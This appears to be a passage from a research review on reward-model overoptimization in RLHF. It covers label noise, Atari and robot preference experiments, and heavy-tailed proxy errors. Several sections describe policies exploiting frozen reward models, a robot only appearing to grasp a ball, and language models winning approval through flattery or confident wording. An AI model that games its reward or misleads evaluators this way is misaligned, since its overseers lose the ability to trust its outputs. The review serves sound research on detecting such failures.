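Experiments by Coste and colleagues fall between the two. With clean labels and n up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats, they found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n, and they added noise partly to make it visible. But some of their individual 44-million-parameter proxies overoptimized even with clean labels, so noise is not necessary for overoptimization, at least with small proxies. The proxies' losses on held-out labels did not predict which ones overoptimized, and the one with the highest loss was not among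 them.

The results are consistent with each other if a poor proxy causes the fall and random label errors can make a proxy poor. Reversing a fraction f of labels multiplies the average difference between the better and worse answers' labels by 1 − 2f. To detect a weak preference just as reliably, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. At f = 25%, that is four times as many labels, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels carried about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that their proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 labels. The threshold could differ for a 7-billion-parameter proxy, but the comparison shows how reversing labels could have an effect similar to using a much smaller dataset.

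This explanation also fits the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, in which the peak gold score still grew with the number of comparisons even with a third of the labels changed. Those runs suggest that noise averages out with enough data. If random errors caused most of the fall in AlpacaFarm's human curve, collecting several times as many human labels should delay the fall considerably. If biases specific to individual workers caused it, more labels from the same 16 people would help much less, and labels from more people would help more.

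### Comparisons since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison with newer models and new human labels. The nearest parallel is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared a policy trained on human labels with one trained on labels from a language model. For summaries, people preferred the human-label policy to the starting policy 73% of the time and the AI-label policy 71% of the time, and they were evenly split between the two trained policies. For helpful dialogue, the figures against the starting policy were 64% for human labels and 63% for AI labels.

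These results are much more favorable to simulated labels than AlpacaFarm's, where PPO reached 55% with human labels and 50% with clean GPT-4 labels. But these results compare finished policies, and a model could supply equally useful training labels while being misleading about what happens under heavier optimization. Both trained policies also wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, which may have influenced the people judging them.

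*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a smaller study, compared human and automated judges instead of training labels. Four annotators and an automated judge evaluated policies trained on different sets of labels, and they agreed on which policy was better in all six comparisons. Like AlpacaFarm's rank correlation, this supports using a model to decide which of two policies is better, but it does not test whether the model would detect a decline at the same point in training as people would.

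A new version of AlpacaFarm could use more realistic errors than random reversals. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which presents a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements, includes three sets of training labels with simulated human error, each with 15% noise. One set uses all the dissenting labels of a randomly chosen annotator, another uses randomly drawn dissenting labels, and the third uses random reversals. Training a proxy on each set would show whether patterned human errors cause an earlier fall than random ones at the same rate.

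The human judgments would not be very expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for their training labels and $242 to evaluate each policy, or 30 cents per comparison. At those prices, judging a curve with ten policies would cost about $2,400. Detecting differences of two percentage points would take about 9,800 comparisons per policy, as calculated earlier, which would raise the cost to about $29,000.

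## Atari games and simulated walkers, where human labels can be checked against a known score

In the language experiments, a person or another model made the final judgment of each answer, so nobody could measure how far that judgment was from the truth. Video games and simulated robots avoid this problem because a game has a score, and a physics simulator records exactly how fast a robot moved and how upright it stood. Researchers can hide the score from the policy, train the policy on people's comparisons of short video clips, and then use the score to measure how well it learned the task.

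The score serves as true quality, V. A program can also produce synthetic labels by always preferring the clip that earned more points. For these labels H equals V, so a policy trained on them can fail only through fitting error or a weakness in the training algorithm. Human labels add evaluator error. Other things being equal, the difference in score between a policy trained on human labels and one trained on synthetic labels measures the effect of that error.

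### The exchange rate between human and synthetic labels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) checked human labels against a known score on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better one or declared a tie, usually within five seconds. The reward model and the policy trained at the same time, so new labels kept covering the policy's latest behavior.

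Most policies trained on 5,500 human labels per Atari game did about as well as policies trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often matched policies trained on 3,300 synthetic labels, 40% fewer. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

Random mistakes alone could produce a discount of this size. By the rough rule applied earlier to AlpacaFarm's reversed labels, an error rate of 11% would make 5,500 labels worth about 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest two further causes. Contractors working on the same run may have been inconsistent with one another, and they labeled at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the policy's behavior. Uneven labeling would lower the policy's score even if every label were correct.

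The gap between human and synthetic labels varied by task, however. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than training on synthetic labels or even the real score. A policy early in training seldom passes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing. Human labels also did better on the Ant robot, because the contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

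Random errors can't make human labels better than correct ones, so in Enduro and Ant, people's labels seem to have differed from the score in a consistent way that happened to help. But each human result is a single run, while the synthetic curves are averages of three or five runs, so luck may explain some of the differences between tasks.

### Random mistakes and misdirected rewards

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to separate random errors in human labels from systematic ones. Their policies learned nine Atari games from an expert's recorded play and up to 6,800 comparisons. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

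A policy can score badly in this setup for four reasons. The reward model may not fit its labels, or the policy may fail to maximize the reward model's output. With human labels, the annotator may also pick the wrong clip by mistake, or may prefer behavior the game doesn't reward. Synthetic labels usually produced reward models that tracked the game score well, so Ibarz and colleagues ruled out poor fitting as the main problem in most games.

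The team added random errors to the synthetic labels at several rates to measure how much harm simple mistakes do. Their human annotators had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Random errors at those rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none and few labels carry information. The team concluded that even there, mistakes only partly explain why human labels did worse than synthetic ones.

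Much of the rest came from what the annotators chose to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the policy became passive. In Breakout and Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The policy learned to drop the ball sometimes, because play then restarts with an easy hit. The annotator presumably didn't want dropped balls either, so part of the problem may be how the reward model weighed a hit against a miss. In Pong, doubling the number of human labels also improved the policy significantly, which we wouldn't expect if a fixed bias were the only problem.

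Annotators also liked clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps because they hoped to encourage exploration. Their labels instead created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behavior. A move can look like progress in a 1.7-second clip but achieve nothing when the policy keeps repeating it.

Randomly reversing labels would reproduce the annotators' accidental mistakes but not the passive explorer or the dropped balls. The 5% to 10% figure may also overstate how often those mistakes happened. If it counts every disagreement with the game score as a mistake, it includes some of the annotators' deliberate choices.

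Some of those choices, such as rewarding hits in Breakout, may have come from the instructions. The guide that Christiano and colleagues gave contractors for Breakout lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors in the same way, to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

In the same project, Ibarz and colleagues froze successful reward models trained on synthetic labels and trained new policies against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, so overoptimization occurred without any evaluator error. When labels kept arriving during training, the team saw no lasting exploitation of this kind, because new labels lowered the predicted reward for each loophole once the policy was using it often.

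New labels correct a reward model only when the annotator recognizes behavior as bad. In Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, people kept labeling throughout training, yet the final reward models were still misaligned with the score.

### When errors follow a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it matters which labels are wrong when the overall error rate stays fixed. They corrupted synthetic labels for a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, either at random or on particular pairs, such as those with similar movements or those the reward model was least certain about.

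At an error rate of 10%, patterned errors led to a lower final score than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. The quadruped averaged 575 points with random errors and 326 when the errors fell on similar-looking pairs that also left the reward model uncertain. Results varied widely between runs, and for the walker, half of the types of patterned error did less harm than random errors. The training method, RIME, tries to detect and correct wrong labels, and its designers tested it on random errors, so some of the extra harm may reflect a weakness of RIME.

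Patterned errors can also be nearly harmless. When Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images of a cart balancing a pole, it mislabeled 45.8% of the pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. The policy trained on these labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. However, all the errors in this study came from programs and models, and the researchers leave the question of how often people make similar errors to future work.

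### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger comparison using human labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, training each policy for 500,000 steps. In ten rounds, the last at step 190,000, people labeled 200 pairs of clips, and the team used 100 of them to update the reward model. For comparison, a program labeled pairs using the task's own reward function.

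Fifty people judged each pair, and 2,033 people took part in total. They could choose either clip, call it a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the most common answer became the label. A vote this large removes most random error. If each person independently picked the better clip 70% of the time, a majority of fifty would be right more than 99% of the time. Any large difference between the human and synthetic labels is therefore probably systematic.

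The team reported normalized returns, which divide a policy's score by that of a policy trained directly on the reward function. A value of 1 means that the policy trained from preferences scored equally well. The table averages these returns over each part of training and over ten runs.

| Part of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round (steps 0–190,000) | human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
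| Up to the last round (steps 0–190,000) | synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round (steps 190,000–500,000) | human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round (steps 190,000–500,000) | synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While labels were arriving, human and synthetic labels gave nearly equal results. Afterwards, the policies trained on synthetic labels did better, by a wide margin for standing and a small one for running. A researcher who stopped at step 190,000 would have concluded that the program was an excellent substitute for people.

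At the very start, people did better than the program. The first round used the same clips for every task and both kinds of labels, all taken from a policy that had not yet learned anything about the tasks. After 20,000 steps of training on those labels alone, the normalized returns were:

| Labels from the first round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

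Metcalf and colleagues think human labels worked better because they included ties. The crowd called many pairs equal, while the program always picked a winner, even when both clips showed almost random movement. This is plausible, since a forced choice between two useless movements could teach the reward model something irrelevant, but the team didn't test it by removing the ties.

In that first round, the crowd's label matched the program's for 71% of pairs in the standing task, 75% in the walking task and 58% in the running task. But the two policies performed most alike on running. As in AlpacaFarm, label agreement didn't predict how similar the trained policies would be.

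### Does human judgment get worse as training proceeds?

Metcalf and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people make more errors as training progresses. Early on, one clip may show a figure lying on the ground and the other a figure halfway to its feet, so the choice is easy. Later, both figures may be standing, and the program can still measure small differences in height or posture that people miss. On this account, people can guide a policy most of the way to the target behavior, but not all the way.

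If this is right, evaluator error depends on the policy as well as the person, starting small and growing as optimization improves the outputs. Neither a gold model that labels every pair correctly nor a simulated annotator with a constant error rate captures this growth, so either could place the peak too late.

The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. In the last two rounds, agreement between the crowd and the program fell for walking, but it rose for running and rose slightly for standing, where the later gap was largest. People also agreed with one another more as training went on. Their Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people were finding it harder to tell the clips apart, one would expect less agreement or more ties. Ties did become more common again for walking and running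 after step 110,000, but they kept declining for standing.

The timing also allows another explanation, that flaws in the reward model trained on human labels may have been present for some time, with each new round of labels limiting their effect. The gap opened when the labels stopped, and for the remaining 310,000 steps the policies optimized against frozen reward models, the condition under which Ibarz and colleagues saw policies exploit loopholes. The synthetic reward models were frozen too and did much better, so the human labels must have left gaps or errors in the reward model. But the results don't show whether these flaws came from the final rounds of labels or from earlier ones. Continuing the human labels to step 500,000, or stopping both kinds at step 100,000, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

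High agreement did not mean the labels were useful either. When the team trained on the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed on most, the normalized return for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Standing also got worse, while running improved slightly. Filtering for consensus should remove random mistakes, but evidently it can also remove useful information.

In other studies, whether human labels lead to worse results than synthetic ones depends on the task and the algorithm. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones across seven datasets. Two walker datasets account for the whole net difference. On one of them, the score was 108.1 with synthetic labels and 90.8 with human ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization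 without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods tested did significantly worse with synthetic labels than with human ones.

### What people compare when they compare clips

Most of these experiments generate synthetic labels by adding up the reward within each clip and preferring the clip with the larger sum. Reward models usually assume that people choose the same way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. They call this shortfall regret.

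Let S be the summed reward in a clip, and let B be the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onward. When actions have predictable results,

regret = B(start) − [S + B(end)]

Suppose a delivery van earns 50 points for the step that reaches its destination and loses 1 point for every other step. Two clips begin five steps from the destination, where B is 46. In the first, the van drives two steps closer, where B is 48. In the second, it drives two steps farther away, where B is 44. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual synthetic label is a tie. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with regret in place of reward, they prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

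Summed reward can even be higher for the worse clip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the car hits it, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip, so the car about to crash gets the higher total.

To test the idea on people, the team taught workers on Mechanical Turk the rules of a van-delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these modestly better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62; guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for summed reward, so a good deal of human judgment in this simple game fits neither formula.

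Even so, the result suggests that some apparent evaluator errors in the Atari experiments may be sound judgments. A contractor who rewards a car in Enduro for closing in on another is right by the standard of regret, because the car's prospects have improved. Punishing a death in Montezuma's Revenge may also be right, since losing a life can reduce the points still obtainable even if it doesn't lower the score immediately. The harm could then come from the reward model treating judgments about future prospects as immediate rewards or penalties.

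Knox and colleagues also proved that the wrong assumption can leave errors that no amount of data removes. In the van example, suppose every reward rises by two points, including the reward for arriving, so that an ordinary step earns +1 instead of −1. The summed rewards of any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so preferences based on summed reward don't change. But the best policy is now to drive around forever. If preferences follow regret and the developer fits the reward model on that assumption, unlimited data always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

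With the human data, the regret and summed-reward assumptions both led to near-optimal policies when there were about 180 preferences or more, while regret succeeded more often with about 90 or fewer. But the team had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without them it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) offer another alternative besides regret in *Preference Transformer*. They suggest that people give extra weight to striking moments and that earlier events affect how they judge later ones. They built a reward model that learns such weights and compared it with a standard one on the same human labels. Across four maze tasks, training with the standard model gave an average score of 20, training with theirs gave 49, and training on the real task reward gave 59. Most of the apparent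 loss in score from using human labels in these mazes therefore came from the standard model's way of turning labels into rewards.

How people judge clips also depends on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought people's preferences close to either formula by showing them the relevant quantity for each clip or by training them to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings. For one of the formulas, the training failed to carry over to a new task, perhaps because people got tired. The contractors in the Atari experiments had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, which probably pushed them toward summed reward.

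The difference between the two formulas matters little for most chatbots, because training treats a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

### Where the score and the task come apart

A known score is a useful check on human labels only if it rewards what the labelers were supposed to judge, and the match is imperfect. The standard scores for the robotics tasks penalize large joint torques, which nobody can see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty. But they also told contractors to judge the Hopper and Walker robots by how far the robot's center moved to the right, using height to break ties, and these criteria only approximate the score.

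In the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, the figure trained on human labels to walk learned to run instead, at times with both feet off the ground. Policies for that task still earned 80% of the reference score late in training. Someone who expected walking could reasonably rate this behavior lower than the reward function does. Synthetic labels have an advantage in such cases because they come from the same function that grades the final policy. Some of the measured human error may therefore be disagreement about the task.

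The judgments are also much easier than those in language experiments. A clip lasts a second or two, and most of what matters is visible on the screen. Comparing two long technical answers requires following the argument and checking the facts, so the error rate there is probably higher than 5% to 10%.

A simulated robot can mislead people by how it looks, as one robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp a ball. A language model can also learn to win approval with words, by sounding confident, flattering the reader or citing a convincing source. A walking figure can't do this, so experiments with games and walkers don't measure how many more mistakes people make when a model does.

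## How large the rare errors are in reward models and in people

The Atari and walker experiments measured how often people's labels disagree with a known score, but under strong selection the size of the rarest errors can matter more than the error rate. For large n, the result of best-of-n depends almost entirely on the top of the proxy's ranking. The selected output comes from the top 1% of that ranking 47% of the time when n = 64, and from the top 0.1% 63% of the time when n = 1,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that a flaw affecting only the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. An evaluator can therefore do well on ordinary outputs and still fail once selection is strong enough.

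### A small average error can do more harm than a large one

Suppose the proxy score P is true quality V plus an independent error X, and both V and X are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with score p:

E[V | P = p] = E[V] + (p − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

In regressional Goodhart, the amount by which a score exceeds the mean divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If both are standard normal, half of any score is quality on average, and outputs scoring at least 10 have an average quality of about 5.1.

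Now suppose the error is 20 for one output in 1,000 and zero for the rest. An output with zero error scores at least 10 only if its quality is at least 10, which happens about once in 10²³ outputs. Nearly every output scoring at least 10 therefore has the error of 20, and the average quality of these outputs is close to 0.

By the usual tests, the second evaluator is much better. Its average absolute error is 0.02, versus 0.80 for the first, and it picks the better of two random outputs 99.9% of the time, versus 75%. But the ranking reverses under best-of-n selection, and the average quality of the selected outputs shows when.

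| n | Quality with normal error | Quality with rare jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

Up to n = 100, the evaluator with rare jumps gives better results. By n = 1,000, at least one output usually has the jump and wins whatever its quality. At n = 10,000, about ten outputs have the jump. Quality recovers because the jumps are all the same size, so the best of those outputs wins. If the errors varied in size and had no upper limit, a larger search would keep finding larger errors.

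### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score has a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy in KL divergence.

The proof constructs such a policy. Let the initial policy's scores average zero, and let T(t) be its probability of producing an output that scores above t. The new policy produces these outputs with probability c/t instead. Since each scores more than t, they raise the average by roughly c points or more. The cost in KL divergence is about

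(c/t) · log(c / (t · T(t)))

Suppose T(t) = 1/t³ for large t, and take c = 10. With t = 10,000, the policy produces an extreme output one time in a thousand. This raises its average score by at least 10 points and requires a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, T(t) = e^(−t), the required divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became. With a normal tail, it would grow with t.

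If true quality has a light tail, a policy with a small KL divergence can change average quality only slightly. When quality is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 0.2 standard deviations. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while average quality stays near its starting value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument does not require error and quality to be independent. It applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and suitable next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts.

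The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which might still improve quality. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(λP), where P is the proxy reward and λ grows as the penalty weakens. Because P is the sum of quality V and error X, e^(λP) equals e^(λV) · e^(λX). With V and X independent, the error term does not change how strongly the policy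 favors high quality, so average quality still rises even though some of the optimization goes into increasing error.

The tail matters in a similar way when a developer accepts outputs that score above a high threshold. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability T(t) = 1/t³. An answer two points better than average is then only 6% more likely than an average answer to pass a threshold of 100, because it needs an error above 98 instead of 100. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs, provided that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. With a standard normal error, the same two points would make passing more than 10⁸⁰ times as likely, and accepted outputs would keep getting better as the threshold rose.

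El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also conclude that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues checked the theory with simulated best-of-n up to n = 65,536. With normally distributed errors, quality rose throughout. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO, adding a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The proxy score passed one billion as the answers filled with "the", even though the training adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

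A heavy tail may have no visible effect in a limited experiment. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512, drawing errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail gets lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. Quality rose and then fell with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. It rose throughout with 30, although their theorem implies that it must eventually return to its starting level.

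### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They give an example with standard normal quality and a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, almost every output with an extreme score is a mediocre one that the proxy overrates, so the average quality of accepted outputs can't keep growing. It approaches 1 as the threshold rises. (A footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0, but better outputs within the mediocre range still pass the threshold more easily.)

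Strong enough selection on a proxy can even make quality worse than that of a random output. Gui and colleagues prove that this happens if the proxy's errors are normally distributed and vary most for the worst outputs. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal quality and error with a covariance of C. For outputs scoring above a high threshold m, average quality is approximately

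m · (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C)

If quality varies more than the error, this fraction is always positive, so stronger selection keeps improving quality. But if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and C = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. An evaluator with such errors would overrate bad answers and underrate good ones enough to reverse their order.

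Errors with heavier tails aren't always worse. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors mostly occur on low-quality outputs. Selection drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Even in a simple mathematical model, knowing how heavy the error's tail is isn't enough to predict the effect of optimization.

### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that they generated with the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat.

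One of their tests was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. For a tail proportional to 1/t^a, the estimate stays near 1/a over a range of k. They also plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions.

| Reward model | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | random tokens | approximately normal |
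| Starling 7B | random tokens | ambiguous |
| Starling 7B | written by Llama 2 7B-chat | approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was near 0.20 for the higher values, which would correspond to a tail of 1/t⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. The exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the data also fit a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text because random tokens are a poor model of what a chatbot writes.

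Random samples contain little information about the extreme tail. An error that never appears in 16,000 independent outputs could still occur as often as about once in 5,300, and best-of-60,000 would usually find one. The team therefore used an algorithm designed to attack language models to search for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The highest-scoring sequence it found was only a few points above typical text and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, about as far as best-of-1.7 million, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so a better algorithm might find larger errors.

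These tests measured the proxy's scores rather than its errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because extreme errors would normally produce extreme scores, unless error and quality both have heavy tails that cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely, but it would happen with a proxy that doesn't penalize rare disasters. If a program that deletes a user's files gets the same score as an ordinary program, the score isn't extreme, but the error may be enormous.

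If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold score in the 2022 experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were dependent, since a policy that triggers errors in the proxy may also produce features that lower the gold score. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that stronger optimization might reveal heavy tails in the open ones too.

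Newer work mostly supports the finding that tails are light on ordinary text. *Sample, Don't Search*, a 2025 paper on choosing among sampled answers, treats the scores for a prompt as normally distributed and reports evidence that this is reasonable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. During training with a KL penalty on these altered scores, a second reward model's score rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in an output's probability, largely prevented the collapse.

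The tail can also change during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's tokens directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model eventually scored the answers lower. This setup is much more artificial than ordinary RLHF, but it shows that a light tail on the initial policy's text doesn't guarantee a light tail on the optimized policy's text.

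Gui and colleagues could measure quality directly because they used problems with checkable answers. They studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One of the six reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one Kwa and colleagues had measured. Using it to pick one of 32 programs lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points, compared with picking at random. Nemotron-340B, a much larger model, lowered it by 7.6 points.

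Measuring the tail of the scores alone would not have identified these failures. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a smaller n would give better results, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Predictions based on the spread of the top scores got only 0.355, compared with 0.983 for the measured quality of top-scoring answers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the highest ones without reordering them doesn't change which answer it selects. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) instead compares the highest score among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones, which determines whether the selected answer is right.

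These results concern the top eighth of small sets of answers. They show that failures near the top can occur with current methods, but they don't show how large an error a search through 60,000 answers would find.

### What preference labels hide about people

The size of rare errors is hard even to measure in people, because a preference label records which answer won but not by how much. If a person slightly prefers answer A to B and vastly prefers A to C, both comparisons produce the same label. Labels from a gold model have the same limitation. The power transformation used by Zhang and colleagues can make a light-tailed score heavy-tailed without changing the order of any two answers. Two gold models related in this way would produce identical noiseless labels, so no proxy could learn from those labels which tail was real.

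Gao and colleagues dealt with a milder version of this problem. Their noiseless labels left out the gold model's confidence, so they later rescaled the proxies' scores using the probabilities implied by the gold model's scores, but people don't supply such probabilities.

Repeated labels provide some information about the size of a lead, because larger leads should produce fewer disagreements. But once a lead is large enough that people almost never disagree, the labels can't show how large it is. Suppose fifty people compare two answers and all choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of less than 2.8 points would produce this result less than 5% of the time, but leads of 10 and 1,000 points would both produce it nearly always.

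The estimated size also depends on the assumed noise distribution. Suppose a person prefers A to B when A's lead plus random noise is above zero. The table compares three noise distributions, each scaled so that the person prefers A 73.1% of the time when it leads by one point.

| Win rate | Lead with normal noise | Lead with Bradley–Terry noise | Lead with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
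| 95.3% | 2.7 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 359 |

The Cauchy distribution has a very heavy tail, so it allows occasional mistakes even when one answer is far better. A 99.9% win rate could therefore mean a lead of five points or several hundred, depending on the noise distribution. Telling the distributions apart would require many repeated comparisons of very unequal answers, but most preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair.

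The size of people's errors depends on true quality as well as on their judgments, so even a perfect estimate of their judgments would not be enough to measure it. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons doesn't solve this. Whether human errors have a heavy tail also depends partly on how one measures harm. On a scale from 1 to 10, nobody can overstate an answer's rating by more than nine points, so errors measured in points cannot have a heavy tail. If someone gives a 9 to a tidy-looking program that will delete a company's records, the error is at most eight points. Measured in money lost, the same error may be thousands of times larger than the error on a clumsy but harmless program.

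None of the human experiments described earlier measured the tail of people's errors under optimization. They report win rates, agreement rates and average scores, which one misjudgment in 10,000 outputs would hardly affect. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball shows that people can badly misjudge an output, but one case doesn't show how common such errors are or how much larger they get.

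Random sampling would be an expensive way to measure people's rare errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one misjudgment that occurs once in 60,000 outputs, researchers would need about 180,000 judgments and a reliable way to recognize the mistake. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per comparison, the judgments alone would cost $54,000. Optimizing a policy against human approval and then checking its answers would find such mistakes much more efficiently, although it would not show how often they occur in ordinary answers.

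### What a gold model can measure

A gold-model experiment makes the tail of the proxy's fitting error much easier to measure. Researchers can score tens of thousands of answers with both the proxy and the gold model, put the scores on a common scale and examine the largest differences. They can repeat this during policy training to see whether the tail gets heavier. Kwa and colleagues could not do this because they had no second score to treat as the truth. Comparing the two models would still miss errors that they share.

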